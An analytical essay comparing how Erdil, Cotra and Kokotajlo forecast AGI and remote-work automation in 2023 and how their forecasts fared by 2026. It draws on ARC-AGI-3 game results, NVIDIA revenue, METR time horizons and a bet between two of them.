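The closest thing to the learning part of this test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed on their first attempt, so a model can't do well through trial and error alone. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

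By September, AI had nearly solved the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a different one. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in December, again with the non-standard harness.

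With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other harness preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by making the same kind of change. Zeng and colleagues got 99% on the public games from older models by having them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. In these cases, engineers used tools to make up for weak in-context learning, as Cotra had predicted in 2023 they could.

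ARC-AGI-3 is still very different from a first-person shooter, because its games are tiny and nothing happens until the player moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but suspected that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also pointed out that outsiders know little about how the system works. That matters for Erdil's test, because judging how far a model's skills have transferred requires knowing what it was trained on.

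Agents can also play large commercial games that run in real time. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that sees only the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse. After training on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It also finished the game's expansion, which was not in its training data, and made hours of progress in some entirely new games. But an expansion keeps the controls and most of the rules, and an agent trained on 134 games has probably seen something similar to most new ones. Erdil's test would exclude a whole genre from training. Zou attributes the agent's remaining failures mainly to memory and in-context learning, and no longer to control of the game.

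Training on some games does help models play others. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that two small models gained more than 20 percentage points on a benchmark with no games from their training. On a harder collection, even the strongest commercial models got through only about 60% of the material. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) shows a more basic gap in older-style games, where models handled menus fairly well but struggled to walk up to an object and use it. The best model averaged 49.3%, although the commercial models named in the results are mostly small, cheap versions.

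Familiarity with the games inflates some of these scores. When Lowe and Keemink renamed every term in Slay the Spire, they found that part of the models' skill came from prior knowledge of the game. *PlaySuite* (2026), which covers thousands of free games, also warns that models may have seen the games or their code in training. None of these results shows an agent learning a new genre of real-time game in an hour. But in ARC-AGI-3, a model learned as efficiently as a person in games whose rules it had to discover, and in 2023 Erdil and Cotra both thought that part of the test was far off.

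### The case Erdil made in 2025

In 2023 Erdil defended his date mostly by intuition. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) replaced the intuition with a calculation based on revenue. By then his median estimate for the automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he put the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

Erdil began with the wages that AI would have to replace. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind. To estimate when AI revenue would reach that level, he used the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, because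 it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to the whole industry. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

Erdil expected the growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about ten times more slowly. NVIDIA's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. At that pace, the seven doublings needed would take centuries, which he thought too pessimistic. He settled on a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about 1.4 years and the one after that 2, and all seven take about 26 years.

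So far the slowdown hasn't come. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $463 billion, while the straight line would have given about $308 billion. The annual rate grew by $78 billion in the last quarter, nearly four times the old increase. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, at the early end of the range Erdil got by assuming no slowdown. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as about $130 billion, a rise of 12%, which is smaller than the previous quarter's rise.

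Eighteen months is too short to settle a twenty-year forecast, and the comparison with the internet can support either side. Internet revenue doubled annually for a decade. If the AI boom that began with ChatGPT in late 2022 also lasts a decade, it will end at about the time NVIDIA's revenue reaches the threshold. Measured by size, the comparison favours Erdil, because internet revenue growth slowed at around $800 billion a year, which NVIDIA could reach within a year.

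The larger problem is that revenue doesn't measure when capable systems exist, which is what resolves the remote-work question. Revenue reaches $20 trillion only after employers have bought those systems, and only if AI labour costs about as much as human labour. If AI is much cheaper, it could do all the work while earning far less. NVIDIA's sales also measure how much companies are willing to invest in chips, and companies can invest too much.

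Erdil expected AI labour to be expensive at first. He argued that computers have their greatest advantage on tasks that evolution never prepared people for. They are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. He therefore assumed that automating all remote work would initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. At his estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a brain, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million brains. With cheaper chips and $10 trillion a year of spending, he expected the total to reach ten times the computing power of all human brains in twenty years.

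The ARC-AGI-3 results only partly fit this argument. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, a lot for puzzle games that people can also solve. But more capable agents aren't always more expensive. With the standard harness, the run at the highest reasoning setting cost about half as much as the one at medium and scored far better, because the model needed fewer moves. Erdil acknowledged that AI has other advantages, such as training a system once and running many copies, but he saw no sign of them yet in revenue per chip.

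A software-only singularity, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI software without matching growth in chips, would undercut the whole calculation. Erdil thought this unlikely because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and because experiments need computing power and data. He added that many of the best software ideas work only at large scale, so researchers can't find them without more chips. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic credits much of the company's recent acceleration to extra computing power for experiments, which supports Erdil's point that experiments need it.

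He put the chance of such a singularity in the next decade at about 10%, defining it as a tenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress that lasts at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He also said that his arguments against it were "not very strong", and that if they failed, it was about as likely as not. These figures imply about an 80% chance that the arguments hold, which is high for arguments he considered weak.

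## How the predictions fared and how each forecaster revised

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a short six-stage scenario, from a better model than GPT-4 in early 2024 to superintelligence in late 2026. All three forecasters then gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage, assuming events had followed the scenario up to that point.

Kokotajlo later had to explain that the scenario was a thought experiment to find out how people would change their minds, not his median forecast. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year of that, so his actual forecast was the same scenario taking another year or two.

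### The six stages

| Stage | Date | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | A version trained as a general assistant becomes a hit | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
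| 4 | Mid-2025 | Millions treat the model as a coworker, and AI researchers get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | The next model does practically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Late 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three forecasters' reactions are easier to compare as odds. Reaching stage 4 would raise Kokotajlo's probability from 50% to 90%, which takes his odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. Cotra's odds would go from 1:4 to 3:1, a factor of 12, and Erdil's from about 1:16 to 3:7, a factor of about 7. The three therefore roughly agreed on how strong the evidence from stage 4 would be. Erdil would still be at only 30% because he started so low.

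Reaching stage 5, by contrast, multiplies Erdil's odds by about 44 and the other two's by only about 2. The percentages also limit the probability each forecaster can have given to stage 5 following stage 4. Erdil's 30% at stage 4 has to include the cases where stage 5 follows and leads to AGI. Since he would be 95% sure of AGI at stage 5, he can have given that step a probability of at most 30/95, or about 32%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 86% for Cotra and 95% for Kokotajlo.

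Erdil's crux was whether a very useful assistant would soon become a system that does everything. The factor of 44 depends on his reading of stage 5 as AI running the whole company, not just its research. The figures are also rough because, as Habryka notes, the group ran short of time.

### Which stage had the world reached by 2026?

In 2026 Kokotajlo commented under the dialogue that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months late. The main thing missing was continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring skills as it works, though companies were updating their models about once a month.

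Another commenter pointed out that this would mean the three should now give 90%, 75% and 30% to AGI within the next two and a half years, since stage 4 in the scenario came about two and a half years before the end of 2027. The commenter thought their actual probabilities were all lower, and doubted that many people other than programmers trusted an agent with their work and passwords. Kokotajlo conceded that stage 3 was arguably the right answer, but thought the world was closer to stage 4.

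Erdil declined to make the update he had promised. He couldn't remember what he had taken stage 4 to mean, and since he didn't now see a 30% chance of "superintelligent AGI" in the next few years, he supposed he had imagined something more impressive. This defence is weak because a forecaster could use it to excuse almost any forecast.

His other argument was better. He placed the actual world at about the 75th to 80th percentile for speed of AI progress among those he had thought possible in late 2023, and said that only a world above the 90th would justify raising his probability of AGI from 6% to 30%. The arithmetic supports this. If AGI had a 30% chance throughout the fastest fifth of his worlds and none elsewhere, the total would be 6%. The chance is surely higher than 30% in the very fastest worlds, so it must reach 30% somewhere above the 80th percentile.

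Erdil had warned during the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge, and he thought he had been right. But he said his forecasts of the rate of progress had been "consistently too bearish about the median world". He suggested a simple correction to the scenario, multiplying the time from November 2023 to each stage by 1.7. This puts stage 2 in 2025, around the release of OpenAI's o3, and stage 3 in late 2025, when Erdil first felt comfortable letting AI write code without reviewing all of it. Stage 4 would follow in the last quarter of 2026.

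If the same factor applies to the remaining stages, stage 5 arrives in September 2027 and superintelligence in the summer of 2028. Erdil didn't make that extrapolation, and his doubts about the next few years suggest that he expects the pattern to break. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously, so stage 5 was still some way off.

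### The bet

Kokotajlo and Erdil made a bet over dinner, and Kokotajlo posted the terms on 29 November 2023. He had many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but as a philosopher who didn't code he needed engineers to build and run them. The bet is about when AI assistants can replace those engineers for most of his ideas, while he still designs the experiments and interprets the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. They bet no money, but agreed that Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happens by late November 2027, and Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's if it doesn't.

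Neither of them brought up the bet in their 2026 exchange. Kokotajlo looks likely to win it, since small experiments are well within what coding agents now attempt and the deadline is almost a year away. The result could still be disputed, because "most" is open to interpretation and someone who doesn't code will struggle to tell a correct experiment from one with a subtle bug.

### METR's time horizons

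In early 2025 Kokotajlo answered Erdil's doubts about coherence and agency by citing METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best models were then at about 40 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every 200 days. Kokotajlo thought that in perhaps four years AI could do a day's research or coding as well as a professional. He added that this is a higher standard than succeeding at day-long tasks half the time.

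At 200 days per doubling, the horizon would have taken about two years to reach eight hours, but it took about one. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the record in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the time horizon's doubling time at seven months until the middle of 2024 and four months since. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives about three and a half months for recent models. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold with a seven-month doubling time, 8-fold with four months and nearly 11-fold with three and a half.

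The measurements became much less precise as the models improved. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least sometimes but only four reliably. By July the best models had reached the top of the scale, and Wiblin could only say that they often complete tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

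Wiblin also explains why a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day and a half:

- The tasks are fairly cleanly specified and come from software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where a computer can often check the answer. AI companies have trained hardest on this kind of work.
- The people METR timed were new to the code. An employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time.
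- By METR's rule of thumb, a 50% success rate means that the model always succeeds at a third of the tasks, sometimes at another third and never at the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle third.

The horizons therefore count against part of Erdil's case. Models now keep a coding project on course for far longer than they did when he called progress "on trend", and the improvement has sped up. But the horizons are much weaker evidence about the large share of remote work where the goal is unclear and nobody can quickly check the result.

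### Kokotajlo's date moved later and then earlier

The forecasts since 2023 use several different milestones, so the dates below are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Cotra | January 2025 | not exactly defined | about 2031 or 2032 |
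| Erdil | early 2025 | complete automation of remote jobs | about 2055 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | full automation of remote work | about 2045 |

In January 2025, fourteen months after the dialogue, Kokotajlo still expected AGI in 2027. Agents had improved faster than he expected during 2024, but new foundation models had come more slowly, and GPT-5 had not yet been released.

He moved the date later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) finds a similar pattern among other forecasters. Several moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier.

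By then Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid path to superintelligence. The group mainly forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AIs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons why Kokotajlo moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the METR doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

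The second change shortens his timeline by about six months at his new doubling time, and it is largely a judgement call. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed this as a huge weakness of the method, since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

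For the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so subtracting 1 leaves only the gain. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The current uplift is the least certain of the three. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The date moves to about May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and to about September 2027 with 4, so even this disagreement changes it by less than two years.

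Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. In a separate check against *AI 2027*, actual progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

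The August revision made his dates slightly earlier overall. It also settled an ambiguity by making all its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later than the published ones. The AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast by late November.

Neither of the project's main milestones matches the remote-work question. An Automated Coder only has to write software, while the stronger milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, has to equal the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader observed in August that Kokotajlo's median for the stronger milestone was less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029. His equivalent date for remote work probably falls between his dates for the two milestones. That would be a year or more later than the 2027 he gave in the dialogue,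 but only about two years away, whereas 2027 was four years away when he gave it.

### Cotra's forecast became much shorter

By January 2025 Cotra's timelines were substantially shorter and close to Ryan Greenblatt's, at around seven years. She now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and other engineers at Redwood Research and METR, because they understood the arguments and had more practical experience with agents. Her forecast therefore provided little independent support for his.

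Cotra changed her mind because AI agents were improving faster than she had expected. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started a programme to fund tests of these agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to be halfway to solving the tests by the end of 2024 and to solve them around 2026. Instead, they were on course to solve them in early 2025, about twice as fast.

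One commenter objected that on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams and that an ordinary professional would need much longer.

Consumer products again fell short of Cotra's expectations. She had expected an agent that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use, and she had expected it to arrive before agents could do hour-long coding tasks. She said that if she had seen both this assistant and the faster progress on benchmarks, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo hardly counted the missing assistant as evidence, because he had long expected useful assistants to become widespread only a year or two before superintelligence.

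Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the revenue error may come from the survey, whose starting figure was probably too low.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest METR time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then, meaning that firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that AI would be better than the top human expert in every domain. She also doubted that AI could write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture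 later that year showed that she had been too cautious on this point.

Cotra revised her horizon forecast less than two months after making it. By March, when she had joined METR, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) had raised it from 24 hours to more than 100, if METR could still measure a horizon that long. She kept her 10% probability that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, which other forecasters had told her seemed a bit high, and thought full automation much more likely within three or five years. But for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out in the near future.

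Part of Cotra's reasoning reversed the task-length hypothesis of her 2020 report. She had come to suspect that very few tasks are inherently long, and that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. She doubted that this would work completely, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

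These forecasts cover software and AI research, and Cotra gave no new median for remote work with them. Someone who expects AI research to be automated within about five years could still expect some remote jobs to take longer, as she argued in the dialogue when describing specialised systems with awkward gaps.

### Erdil's date moved earliest

Erdil made the largest change in calendar years. His median fell from 40 years away to 30 in early 2025 and to about 20 by April, which moved the date from late 2063 to about 2045, more than 18 years earlier. The rest of the 20-year reduction is the time that had passed since the dialogue. By then he had left Epoch for Mechanize, a company he co-founded to build training environments for AI agents.

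The milestone Erdil used in 2025 is also harder to reach than the one in the dialogue, because it requires revenue and not just capable systems. His 2025 median for the original question would presumably have been somewhat earlier than 2045.

Two large revisions in the same direction within a few months suggest that the first was too small. FutureSearch's article cites the general rule that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts. Erdil's admission that he had been consistently too cautious about the pace of progress also suggests that he had revised too little, though not how much further he should go. In the 2026 exchange he gave no new median, saying only that superintelligence had less than a 30% chance of arriving within the next few years.
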